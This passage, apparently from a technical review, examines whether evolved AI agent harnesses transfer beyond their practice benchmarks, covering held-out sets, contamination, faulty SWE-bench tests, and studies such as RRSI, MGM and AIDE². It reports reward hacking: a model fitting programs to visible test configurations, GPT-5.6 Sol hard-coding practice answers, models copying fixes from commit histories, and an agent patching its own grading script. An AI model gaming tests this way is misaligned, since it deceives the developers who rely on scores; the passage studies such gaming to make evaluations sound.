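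Allouah and Duchi also attacked data from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random "routers", each of which sent every prompt to one of two models, and used the feedback to combine them into a final router. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the final router came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it showed the task-by-task results of every submission, unless an earlier one had done at least as well on every task, this happened in 95.2% of trials. This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. However, the accounts of failed runs that guide harness evolution usually reveal far more than a list of task scores.

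### Restraining the search itself

Sealing a test set reveals overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), the method that Xia and colleagues propose, is designed to make the search overfit less. In machine learning, regularisation means adding constraints that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. RRSI leaves every part of the harness open to change but constrains which edits the search proposes and which it keeps.

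When proposing changes, RRSI limits how many separate edits one candidate may contain, from three or four in the early rounds to one at the end, so that late in the search every change in the score has a single cause. The proposing model also sees a record of earlier edits and their effects, which should keep it from retrying failed ideas. If the score stalls for three rounds, the search reserves one of the round's two candidates for a part of the harness it has not yet tried to change.

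When RRSI selects among candidates, a critic model reads each code change before any test and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the practice benchmark. The candidate's score must then be no further below the best so far than chance could explain. Xia and colleagues measured this allowance by running the unchanged harness repeatedly, and on Terminal-Bench it was three passes out of 178 runs. A candidate with a larger gain may increase token use by up to 10%, plus 25% for each additional pass. One early candidate gained seven passes, which permitted an increase of 185%, and RRSI accepted it because it used only 130% more tokens. RRSI rejected a similar candidate that gained three passes for 26% more tokens, because three passes could be luck. Parts of the harness that have produced no recent gain become targets for deletion.

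Xia and colleagues removed the constraints in turn to find out which ones mattered. They used 120 legal tasks for practice in each search, then tested the result on 40 sealed tasks from the same benchmark and on three other suites of office work.

| Version | Practice tasks | Sealed legal tasks | Other suites | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
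| No constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Proposal constraints only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Selection constraints only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unconstrained search scored highest on the tasks it practised on but gained almost nothing on the other suites, where RRSI gained more despite a lower practice score. This difference did not show up on the sealed legal tasks, where all four evolved harnesses scored between 88.7 and 89.2. Those tasks were properly held out, but sealing a held-out set is not enough if its tasks are too similar to the practice tasks.

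The changes each method made to its harness may explain why. Meta-Harness, the best of four earlier methods on the practice tasks, had added 730 words of working instructions that restated how the legal benchmark grades its tasks. TTHE, whose scores fell on the other suites, had added about 8,500 words, some of which applied only to marked-up documents. RRSI had accepted four of 32 candidate edits, which made the agent check its finished files, for example for figures in the sources that were missing from the output. This fits the idea that the changes that generalise are short, although a handful of harnesses is weak evidence.

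RRSI's gains on the five benchmarks outside the practice suites ranged from 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, to 4.7 on the office benchmark JobBench, and all the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. When Xia and colleagues repeated every search from the start, the average on the three office suites was 43.7, compared with 43.6 originally, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. Most of a large practice gain can still fail to carry over. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent's model, RRSI added 14.1 points on the practice suite Terminal-Bench but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

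Extra compute may explain part of the gain. RRSI's harness used 36% fewer tokens than the unconstrained one but 55% more than the original, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain from evolution comes from using more tokens. They did not test the original harness with those extra tokens used for retries. The experiments are good evidence that the constraints improve generalisation compared with an unconstrained search, but weaker evidence that the evolved harness beats the original at equal compute.

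### Comparing visible scores with hidden ones

AutoResearchExam separates selection scores from held-out scores in every run. It has 29 open-ended research tasks, such as making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. An agent can submit any number of times within 24 hours, and after each submission it sees its validation score and the time left. Whenever the validation score reaches a new best, a separate program runs that submission on hidden tests, and the agent never sees the result.

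The benchmark's main measure is the average hidden-test score over the whole run, weighted by time:

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{\sum_i r_i \, \Delta t_i}{T}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the hidden-test score of the leading solution during interval *i*, Δ*t*<sub>i</sub> is the length of the interval, and *T* is the length of the run. Suppose an agent starts from zero in a 24-hour run, finds a solution that scores 0.4, and makes no further progress. Its final score is 0.3 if it finds the solution after 6 hours, but 0.1 if it takes 18 hours. The measure therefore depends on speed as well as generalisation, and the ranking of models changes with the time allowed, as the section on compute budgets explains.

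An agent's hidden-test score can fall while its validation score rises. On the processor task, Claude Fable 5.1 replaced a submission with one that scored higher on validation but lower on the hidden tests. Bespoke Labs calculate the gap between the two scores by subtracting the hidden-test average from the validation average and dividing by the larger of the two. An agent that averages 0.60 on validation and 0.54 on the hidden tests has a gap of 10%.

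As Bespoke Labs point out, a lower score on the hidden tests doesn't prove overfitting, since those tests may be harder. Tracking the gap over time could separate the two explanations, because a gap caused by difficulty would be there from the first submission, while one caused by overfitting should grow as the agent keeps submitting. Across models, the number of submissions had only a weak negative correlation with the hidden-test result (−0.26), so frequent submission alone showed little sign of helping or doing much harm.

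Agents can also score differently on public and private tasks when nothing has leaked, and a tester needs to know by how much. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks, 100 public and 150 private, in which an agent must find and repair security flaws in real software without being told what or where they are. Eleven agents ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical order), and an agent's success rates differed by 2.7 points on average. Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public tasks with 67.8% but scored 63.2% on the private ones, where Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied for first with 67.0%.

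Argon's drop of 4.6 points on the private set is unlikely to mean that it had seen the public tasks, because the benchmark was new and five of the eleven agents did better on the private set. With 100 tasks in one set and 150 in the other, chance alone moves the difference by about 5 points either way. The two sets also differ in content. The public one contains 16 of the 28 tasks on cryptography and secrets, one of the easier categories, but only 4 of the 25 on checking input. These results are most useful as a baseline. If an agent scores 15 points higher on the public tasks a year from now, leakage will be a plausible explanation, but a gap of 5 points will be little evidence of it. The official leaderboard combines all 250 tasks, so anyone looking for leakage will need the separate scores for each set.

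### Keeping the tasks and answers out of reach

An agent whose developers train it only on clean data may still be contaminated, because the public base model they built it from may already have been trained on test items. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined base models across 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

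If the old and new versions of an agent share a model, as Mender's do, both have the same memorised answers. Comparing them can still mislead, because the new harness may be better at getting the model to recall those answers. Tasks created after the model was trained avoid this problem. Mender's developers can use bug reports filed after the model's training data ends, as long as they also check when each bug was first fixed, since a recent report may describe a bug that another version of the project fixed years ago. They will need a new set of reports when they move to a newer model.

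Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues created new tasks instead. They took real software with a known flaw and added new flaws that have no published fix. An agent might still remember the fix for the original flaw, so they checked that the grader rejects it. The inserted flaws remain new to agents as long as they stay private, but they may differ from the mistakes programmers make by accident. Recent reports are the better choice for testing claims about real bug reports.

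Before the search begins, the developers should compare the 400 reports with the 80 that they use for development and selection. They should compare the repairs as well as the text, because two people may report the same bug in different words. Published benchmarks can also overlap. Xia and colleagues had to exclude a whole group of tasks from Frontier-Eng, one of their test benchmarks, because it reused tasks on which their agent had practised. At this stage the developers should also look for faulty tests, a problem in SWE-bench that the next section covers. If they repair a test after seeing the results, they may favour the version they hope will win, even without meaning to.

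During a run, the grader should sit in a separate container, a software environment that the agent cannot open. AutoResearchExam uses a new container for every submission. The grader needs to be hidden even if nobody intends to cheat. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that a language model searching for better programs wrote ones fitted to the test configurations when it could see them, although no prompt had encouraged it to.

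The agent also needs to be cut off from published answers. In CWE-bench, the agent's container can reach only the service that runs the model. Mender's developers would have to restrict access in the same way, and also delete later changes from each copy of a project's history, where the agent may be able to find the accepted repair with a single command. The held-out reports could still leak if the model runs on another company's servers, because every report then passes through them. The developers can ask the company not to keep or train on the data, but they cannot check themselves whether it complies.

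Developers should log every use of the held-out tasks, recording the date, the version of the agent, what they or the agent learned, and any decision that followed. The log should include informal uses, such as running three reports to check that the set-up works. Developers can then see which tasks have moved from the held-out set to the selection set, and count the candidates for the error bound. If they want to follow progress during the search, they can set aside a separate audit set, as Hu and Tang did, and leave the 400 reports unused. If they use the audit results to decide when to stop the search, the audit set becomes part of selection.

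When the choice is final, the developers open the 400 reports once and run both versions on them in the same period. They should decide beforehand how to count runs that crash or never start, because otherwise a version that crashes on hard reports could look better than one that attempts them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, for instance, count an attempt as a failure if the provider's safety filter refuses the task.

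If the new Mender fails the test, the developers can read the failures and fix them, but the 400 reports then become development tasks and the next version needs a fresh held-out set. A team that expects several attempts should collect the extra reports at the start and seal them in separate batches.

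## Testing transfer in coding

Once Mender's developers have sealed their 400 reports, they need a grader that can distinguish repairs that work from ones that only look right. Most coding benchmarks use hidden tests, which are quick and consistent. But many of these tests reject correct work, which makes some published transfer results hard to interpret.

### How hidden tests score a repair

SWE-bench, on which SWE-bench Verified and several later benchmarks are based, takes each task from a change that programmers made to a real project. The agent receives the project as it stood before the change, together with the bug report, and edits files until it decides to stop. The grader applies these edits (the patch) to a clean copy of the project, adds tests the agent has not seen, and runs them.

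A patch must make the tests that failed because of the bug pass, without breaking any test that already passed. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro* gives these two conditions for one of those later benchmarks. There is no partial credit, so if Mender's patch makes all three failing tests for a reported bug pass but breaks one of the project's 240 other tests, it scores zero.

The programmers who made the original change usually wrote the hidden tests to check their own repair. A test may call a new function by the name they gave it, even though the bug report never mentions that name, so a different repair can be correct and still fail.

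The software that runs the tests can also be faulty, so a tester should first try to reproduce someone else's published score. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety did this with OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 and had to fix a few problems in the framework it used.

### Four ways to make coding tasks new

Testing Mender's claim requires new projects, because they can expose a harness that has adapted to one project's folder layout or test command. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, but outside researchers can use only the 731 tasks that are openly available.

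Testing coding agents in languages other than Python exposes any reliance on Python's tools. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, while SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine other languages.

A tester can also change the kind of work. In a terminal task, such as building a program from source or setting up a mail server, the agent must produce a working machine instead of a patch, so a harness gains nothing from trimming its patch at the end of every run.

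Longer tasks test whether an agent can sustain its work over many steps. SWE-bench Pro's tasks, for example, often need changes to several files. On a longer task, the record of the agent's work may exceed what the model can read at once, and an early mistake can affect more of the later work. Longer tasks also cost more to run, so a team can afford fewer of them and its result will be noisier.

Most ready-made suites change several of these things at once. If a gain on short exercises disappears on SWE-bench Pro, the cause could be unfamiliar projects, longer tasks or more code to search. Mender's developers could learn more from two small extra sets, one of short Java repairs and one of Python repairs that span many files.

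### From short exercises to real projects

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a jump of this size in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) is a form of harness evolution that keeps every version of the agent in an archive. Its predecessor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), shows the editing model one failed attempt at a time. MGM can also show it two attempts together. Seeing one version's attempts at two tasks helps the editing model tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. When it sees two versions' attempts at the same task, it can carry over what the better one did.

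Both methods started from the same harness and used the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each had a budget of 200 task runs and 24 edits. The practice set was 60 tasks from Polyglot, which has 225 short exercises in six languages. The researchers then froze the winning harnesses and ran them on 60 tasks from each of two benchmarks based on real projects.

| Harness | Polyglot practice tasks | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
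|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| After HGM | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| After MGM | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

After practising on 60 of the 225 Polyglot exercises, MGM's harness solved 210 of the full set. It must therefore have solved at least 150 of the other 165 (91%), so it did not just memorise its practice tasks.

Gains were much smaller on the real projects than on the practice tasks. MGM closed 86% of the headroom on its practice tasks, but only 12% on SWE-bench Pro and 23% on SWE-bench Multilingual. HGM gained 27 points in practice but barely changed on either benchmark, solving two fewer tasks on one and one more task on the other.

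MGM's changes to the winning harness are a likely reason for the drop. The original harness had the model write a solution without first analysing the project or running tests. MGM added, in turn, an instruction to read the existing code and tests first, a written plan listing the exact names and error messages the tests expect, and a loop that runs the tests and repairs the code up to five times. Liu and colleagues state that agents had no access to private tests or their results during evolution, but it is unclear from the paper whether the harness runs the same test files that decide the score. If it does, part of the Polyglot gain comes from having several tries at the scoring tests. SWE-bench hides its scoring tests, so that part of the gain could not transfer, though reading the code first could still help.

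The gains that did transfer are probably real for this harness, which solved 14 more of the 120 tasks than the original. If the two harnesses disagreed on a quarter of the tasks, chance would typically shift the difference between them by five or six tasks. However, the table is based on one evolution run per method, and a second run of MGM might produce a harness that transfers better or worse. ChatGPT also picked the 60 tasks for each benchmark, so they are not a random sample. Over a third of the Multilingual tasks are in languages that Polyglot lacks, such as PHP and Ruby, but the single score of 55.0% does not show whether the gain extended to those languages.

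### One harness for five kinds of work

Practice on a wider range of tasks ought to produce more general changes. Xu (2026) evolved one harness on five benchmarks at once in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, a study separate from SelfImprove-Bench. Two of the benchmarks involve programming (Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Pro). The others cover phone apps (GAIA2), questions about Treasury documents, and customer service at a bank.

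The starting harness was 49 lines of code, with a short prompt, one tool for running commands and a simple loop. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new training tasks from every benchmark, for a total of 60 per benchmark. The same model, running in the same harness, then read the records and rewrote the harness. Each new version replaced the old one if it ran and stayed within a limit on added code. Because scores played no part in this choice, no version could be kept for a lucky score, but a harmful edit could be kept if it met those two conditions.

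Xu then tested the final harnesses on separate tasks from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before and after | SWE-bench Pro, before and after | Average change on all five, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 50.6%, 63.2% | 62.0%, 61.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mean of three runs | 66.7%, 84.7% | 51.0%, 58.3% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46.0%, 56.3% | 58.0%, 60.0% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
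| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.2%, 55.2% | 51.0%, 34.0% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. A program draws held-out tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and scores both harnesses on the same draw. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the score differences form the interval. Pairing narrows the interval because both harnesses tend to fail on the same tasks. For example, if 100 reports include 12 that only Mender 2 repairs and 4 that only Mender 1 repairs, the gain is 8 points and the paired interval runs from about 0 to 16. If each version had run on a separate set of 100 reports and repaired about half, the interval would run from about −6 to 22.

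A bootstrap over tasks accounts for chance in the choice of held-out tasks, but not for chance in the evolution run. To measure the variation between runs, Xu repeated the whole process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The three harnesses averaged 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2%, compared with 55.7% at the start, so the average gain is reproducible for this model. Scores on single benchmarks varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. The other three models had one run each.

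Transfer to new tasks was clearest on Terminal-Bench, where three of the four models gained 10 to 18 points, although 18 points is only about five of the 29 held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues found no such gain on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The gains may reflect the starting point, a 49-line harness that left a lot to fix. On SWE-bench Pro, only GPT-5.6 Sol clearly improved, and it did so in all three runs.

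The harness from the first GPT-5.6 Sol run was also tested on five benchmarks that were not used to evolve it. Its average score rose by 12.5 points (interval 8.6 to 16.3), more than on the familiar benchmarks, but nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers questions from about 100,000 stored web pages. The score there rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. Two of those four are coding benchmarks. The score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 78%, and on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, the harness solved three more of 53 tasks.

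One fault explains most of this pattern. The starting harness copied the full output of every command into the conversation, so a careless search could exceed the model's input limit and abort the run. Runs aborted this way on 65% of BrowseComp-Plus tasks, 12% of SWE-bench Pro tasks and 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The evolved harness shows the model only part of a long output, and with it the model correctly answered 57 of the 65 BrowseComp-Plus questions that had aborted under the old one. The fix is highly reusable, but it can raise a score only where the fault occurs. An average over unfamiliar benchmarks therefore depends heavily on which ones the tester picked.

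On the familiar benchmarks, too, GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost entirely because fewer runs crashed or timed out. Its wrong answers rose from 33.5% to 36.9% of runs because some runs that used to crash now finished with a wrong answer. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain, by contrast, came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly.

Xu also ran Codex, the harness that OpenAI's engineers built for its models. The evolved GPT-5.6 Sol harness scored about a point higher than Codex on the familiar benchmarks and the same on the unfamiliar ones, and the intervals for both differences include zero. So a harness evolved from 49 lines roughly matched one that engineers built by hand. This is impressive, but it is not evidence that evolution would improve a harness that is already good.

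### What faulty tests do to a transfer result

Many of these results depend on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI no longer recommends either. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is contaminated*, 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required specific function names that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features unrelated to the reported issue. Models could also reproduce some of the original fixes exactly, which suggests that the fixes were in their training data.

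OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the causes include overly strict tests and vague or misleading task descriptions. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes a separate audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

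The effect on a transfer result depends on whether agents can pass the faulty tasks. If *b* is the share of faulty tasks, *g*<sub>s</sub> the gain on sound tasks and *g*<sub>f</sub> the gain on faulty ones, then

$$\text{measured gain} = (1-b)\,g_s + b\,g_f$$

If 30% of the tasks are faulty and no agent can pass them, a true gain of 10 points appears as 7, and only 70 of every 100 tasks can distinguish the agents. This makes a real gain harder to detect but does not create a false one.

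The new harness can show a false gain if it passes more of the faulty tasks for reasons unrelated to the quality of its repairs. For example, it may be better at guessing names in the project's style, or at getting the model to recall a memorised fix. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, a gain of 20 points on those and none on the sound tasks would produce a measured gain of 6 points.

Agents evidently pass some faulty tasks on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI reports that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the best agent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may come from copying. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding models taking solutions from the projects' commit histories.

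The audits weaken the evidence from MGM without overturning it. About 18 of its 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks are likely to be broken, and the harness gained six tasks overall. The harness also tends to copy names and error messages exactly, which can help it pass over-strict tests. Liu and colleagues list the tasks by identifier, so anyone with a list of the broken ones could rescore the result. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual does not depend on either audited set.

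The lack of a gain on SWE-bench Verified in the multi-task study means little. The flawed tasks that OpenAI found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so an agent that cannot pass them would reach at most 84%, and GPT-5.6 Sol started at 78%. The same limit applies to RRSI's gain of 1.8 points on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, the faults may also have affected the search, because the model that rewrote the harness read the test results from 60 practice tasks. When a correct repair fails because of a function's name, those results wrongly suggest a weakness in the agent.

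Mender's developers can look for such faults before they run either version. The accepted repair should pass the hidden tests, and the unrepaired project should fail them. The developers can also ask a programmer to write a second repair from the report alone. If a sound repair fails, the tests require something the report leaves out. This check should cover a random sample of reports, including easy ones. OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that bad repairs can pass.

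### Telling a reusable improvement from a fitted habit

Scores on new tasks show whether a gain transferred. To find out why, a judge can start by reading each change and asking what kind of task it would help with. Cutting long command output helps wherever output is long. The plan in MGM's Polyglot harness requires tests or interface files that the agent can read. A second MGM harness, evolved on SWE-bench Verified, includes a tool for tracing faults in automatically generated documentation. The tool would be useful for Sphinx, a documentation program that supplies some of the benchmark's tasks, but for few other projects.

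Some changes cannot help on new tasks because they only store answers to the practice tasks. In an early trial of the multi-task study, GPT-5.6 Sol evolved a harness for GAIA2 in batches of 12 runs. It wrote the text and answers of practice tasks into the harness's code, even though the study's update prompt describes memorised solutions as worthless. The practice score rose from 31.7% to 55.0%, but the held-out score rose only from 44% to 47%. With batches of 24, the practice score reached 48.3% and the held-out score reached 54%.

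Reading can also mislead, because a general idea can be implemented in a harmful way. All four models in the study added code that shortens the conversation when it grows too long. GPT-5.6 Luna's version could delete everything except the system prompt and the task description. Runs then took longer because the model had lost information it needed. GPT-5.6 Luna interpreted the longer runs as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. This was the main reason its average score fell below that of the 49-line harness.

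It helps to count how often each change is used. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had a fresh copy of the model review the finished work on every task, and the score did not change. The review may still help on other tasks, but this benchmark provides no evidence that it does.

A more direct test is to remove one change at a time from the finished harness and rerun it on tasks from the practice benchmark and on held-out tasks. If the score falls on both, the change is reusable. If it falls only on the practice benchmark, the change is fitted to that benchmark, and if it falls on neither, the change is probably unnecessary. Neither study did this. Liu and colleagues instead removed parts of the search and repeated the evolution. Without comparisons between two versions, the Polyglot score was 74.6% instead of 93.2%, and without comparisons between two tasks it was 79.7%. This suggests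 that both kinds of comparison help the search, but it does not show which of the three changes in the winning harness helped on SWE-bench Pro.

The changes may also depend on one another. MGM's repair loop passes the written plan back to the model, so removing the plan would also weaken the loop. The archive holds the earlier versions, and running each one on SWE-bench Pro would show at which step the gain appeared. Each step accounts for only part of the gain, so this takes more tasks than the main comparison.

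The remaining check is whether the gains hold when the model changes. Liu and colleagues evolved their harness on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where it raised Qwen's score from 68.3% to 78.3% (an appendix gives 61.7% for what appears to be the same run). They then ran it with two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.0% to 75.0%. HGM's harness reached 60.0% with Flash and 70.0% with Pro.

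The harness does not depend on Qwen's peculiarities. However, it was tested on the same 60 tasks on which it had evolved, so behaviour fitted to those tasks could carry over to a new model. The DeepSeek models also ran without extended reasoning, while Qwen ran with it. That may be why DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the stronger model, started so far behind, and a harness that adds planning and checking might only have made up for the missing reasoning.

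A better design is to run the old and new harnesses with both models on held-out tasks. Even then, a gain that disappears with the second model does not necessarily reflect a fitted habit. A stronger model may already do what the harness was adding, or the change may address a problem that only the first model has. For example, Xu's two GLM harnesses gained code that retries a request when the provider cuts off a long response. That could help on any benchmark, but only with a model whose provider does this. Mender's claim is about one unmodified model, so such a change would count towards it.

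## Testing transfer in scientific work

Hidden tests usually show within minutes whether one of Mender's repairs works, and each report has an accepted repair to check the tests against. Research tasks often have neither a quick test nor an accepted answer. To claim that the new harness also helps with scientific work, the developers would need to test it on tasks whose results vary from run to run, whose good answers nobody can list in advance, and which may take days of computing. Some of the most important research questions have no automatic grader.

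### What makes research harder to score

An agent that tries to improve a machine-learning program takes a different route each time, and the program it produces may also score differently each time it runs. The tester has to repeat every task to average out both sources of variation, which takes a lot of compute. For one task in FrontierCS 2, a benchmark discussed below, the budget for scoring a single agent's submissions is 364 hours on high-end GPUs.

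Tasks with several good answers pose a different problem. One design may be fast but large and another slower but small, so giving each a single score requires a choice about how much speed is worth how much size. Open questions are even harder to score, because someone must judge whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the answer matters. Reviewers of scientific papers make these judgements inconsistently. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

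Most tests of research agents avoid the problem by using only tasks that a program can score.

### AIDE², a loop that rewrites a research agent

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a number to improve, such as a model's accuracy. It edits the code, runs it, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed budget for tokens and running its programs. It then returns one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

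In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. If the rewrite gets a higher grade, it becomes the new best version. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, finding good approximate solutions to contest-style optimisation problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Srikanth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash for the inner loop, which uses most of the compute.

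Over eight days the outer loop generated 99 rewrites, making 100 candidates including the original. Seven rewrites in turn became the new best, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The private scores affected which rewrites were kept. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores could have kept them.

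However, the outer loop chose between agents by their private grades, so these tasks are a selection set and some of the rise may be luck. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each, while Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. The final agent also contains a patch for one task's private scoring script, which used to crash on every test case if a single one failed. The repair was sensible, but it means the agent's code could affect its own grade, and the repair may account for part of the rise.

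### Results on four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. ALE-Bench contains long optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench tasks require changes to real research code. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. "Version 47" and "version 85" are the best agents after 47 and 85 steps. The margins are one standard error.

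| Benchmark and measure | Tasks, runs per task | Original | Version 47 | Version 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 10, 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | 22, 3 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, improvement in % | 18, 3 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
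| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 1, 3 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat the original on all four benchmarks under the same limits on cost or steps. With 51 tasks and 223 runs per agent, this is stronger evidence of transfer than most of the coding studies provide. The comparison with the engineers' agent is less clear. It ties with both evolved agents on FML-Bench, and version 85 leads it by only about one standard error on MLE-Bench. The evolved agents' largest clear lead over it is on ALE-Bench, where it did no better than the original and so was not a strong baseline.

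The changes to the agent help explain why the gains carried over. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into each new prompt. Version 85 divides its attempts among five general strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and gives the model only a short summary of earlier work. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the original's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts leave more of a limited budget for further attempts.

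This helps on almost any long task, but it also suggests that part of the gain came from fixing a wasteful starting agent, much like the fix for long command output in Xu's coding study. Five of the original agent's FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's input limit.

The harness also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in version 85 of the harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original harness. But version 85 made no clear difference to Fable 5 on MLE-Bench.

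The grade on the selection tasks kept rising after version 47, but only ALE-Bench shows a clear further gain. Version 47 scored slightly higher than version 85 on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, though both differences are within the margin of error. Srikanth and colleagues expect some reversals like these because the grade averages very different kinds of task. A simpler explanation is that the last two accepted rewrites mainly helped with contest problems.

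### The weather task

Three of the four benchmarks contain new tasks from families already used in the loop. The claim that the gains extend to an unfamiliar domain depends on the fourth, WeatherBench 2, with one task and three runs per agent. The agent had to improve a weather model's forecasts of four quantities, including temperature and wind, for 1 to 15 days ahead. The score measures improvement over the starting model, so 0.79 does not mean that the forecasts are competitive with those of the best systems.

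Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical method in all three runs. The original agent and the engineers' agent each reached a comparable solution at most once. The average and error for the engineers' agent are consistent with one run near 0.79 and two near 0.21. Success on the task therefore seems to depend on whether an agent makes one particular discovery.

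Three runs of each agent are too few to compare their success rates. If version 85 and the engineers' agent were equally likely to succeed, and four of the six runs succeeded, version 85 would still have succeeded in all three of its runs one time in five. More runs would show whether version 85 is more likely to succeed at this task, but only tests on other tasks could show whether the advantage extends to scientific computing in general.

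Weather models were new to the loop, but the agent still edited code, ran it and received a number, as it had throughout its development. The result is promising evidence that the harness can improve code in a new field when the code's performance can be measured. It doesn't show whether the agent can choose a hypothesis or design an experiment.

### Whether the new agent is a better improver

The engineers' agent controlled the outer loop throughout the main run and revised the discovered agents' code. Because the discovered agents never made these revisions themselves, the run could not show that they had become better at improving agents.

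Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test, a form of the swap test described earlier. All six runs started with version 47 as the agent to be improved and lasted 50 steps. Version 47 was also the improver in the outer loop for three of them, and the engineers' agent was the improver for the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 as improver and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The runs led by version 47 neared their final level after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to claim a difference. They conclude only that version 47 was not obviously worse in this role. The main run had also ended at 0.778, so these tasks may leave little room for a better improver to raise grades above 0.78.

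### Beating the code behind a published paper

Unlike AIDE²'s tests, which compare agents with one another, *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares them with published research. Each task starts with the code released with a paper, minus the part that implements the paper's contribution. The agent must try to write a replacement that performs better than the original, using any method. This largely solves the problem of tasks having several good answers, as long as the metrics cover everything that matters.

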